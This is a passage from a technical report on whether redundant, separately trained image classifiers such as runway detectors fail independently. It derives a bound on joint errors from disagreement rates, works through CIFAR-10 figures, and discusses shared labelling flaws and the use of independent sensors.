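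The overlap follows from the error rate and the disagreement rate. Let e be the error rate of each model, D their disagreement rate and J the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Exactly one model is wrong on a share 2(e − J) of the inputs, and the models must disagree on all of those. Therefore 2(e − J) ≤ D, which gives

J ≥ e − D/2

Summers and Dinneen trained 14-layer networks on CIFAR-10 that were about 90% accurate, and pairs of them disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Both networks in a pair were therefore wrong on at least 4.65% of the images, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent. When a given network was wrong, the other was also wrong at least 46% of the time.

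This happens even though separate runs make their random choices independently, because some images are harder than others. Suppose every model classifies the same 80% of the images correctly and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the rest. Each model's error rate is then 10%, and both models in a pair fail on 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the images. In a two-class task they disagree on 10%. These figures are close to the measured ones.

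If the same 46% applied to the two runway detectors, both would miss the runway on about one approach in 220 instead of one in 10,000. The figure for runway detectors could be higher or lower, since the 46% was measured on small photographs and at a much higher error rate. An applicant who claims credit for redundancy should therefore run both models on the same labelled approaches and count the joint failures. Proving a joint failure rate below one in 10,000 takes as many approaches as proving the same rate for a single detector.

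Evidence about training can show why two models might fail together. Models from separate runs share mistakes in the labels and gaps in the data, and often the same starting weights. Systematic labelling errors, such as the mislabelled snowy runways in the earlier example, would probably mislead both detectors. A new seed does not help with such errors, but a different source of information may. The disagreement between Žliobaitė's two temperature models is a fault in a measuring instrument, but a monitor could use it as a warning that one reading is wrong. Similarly, satellite positioning can expose an error that two camera models share, because it does not depend on how a runway looks in snow.
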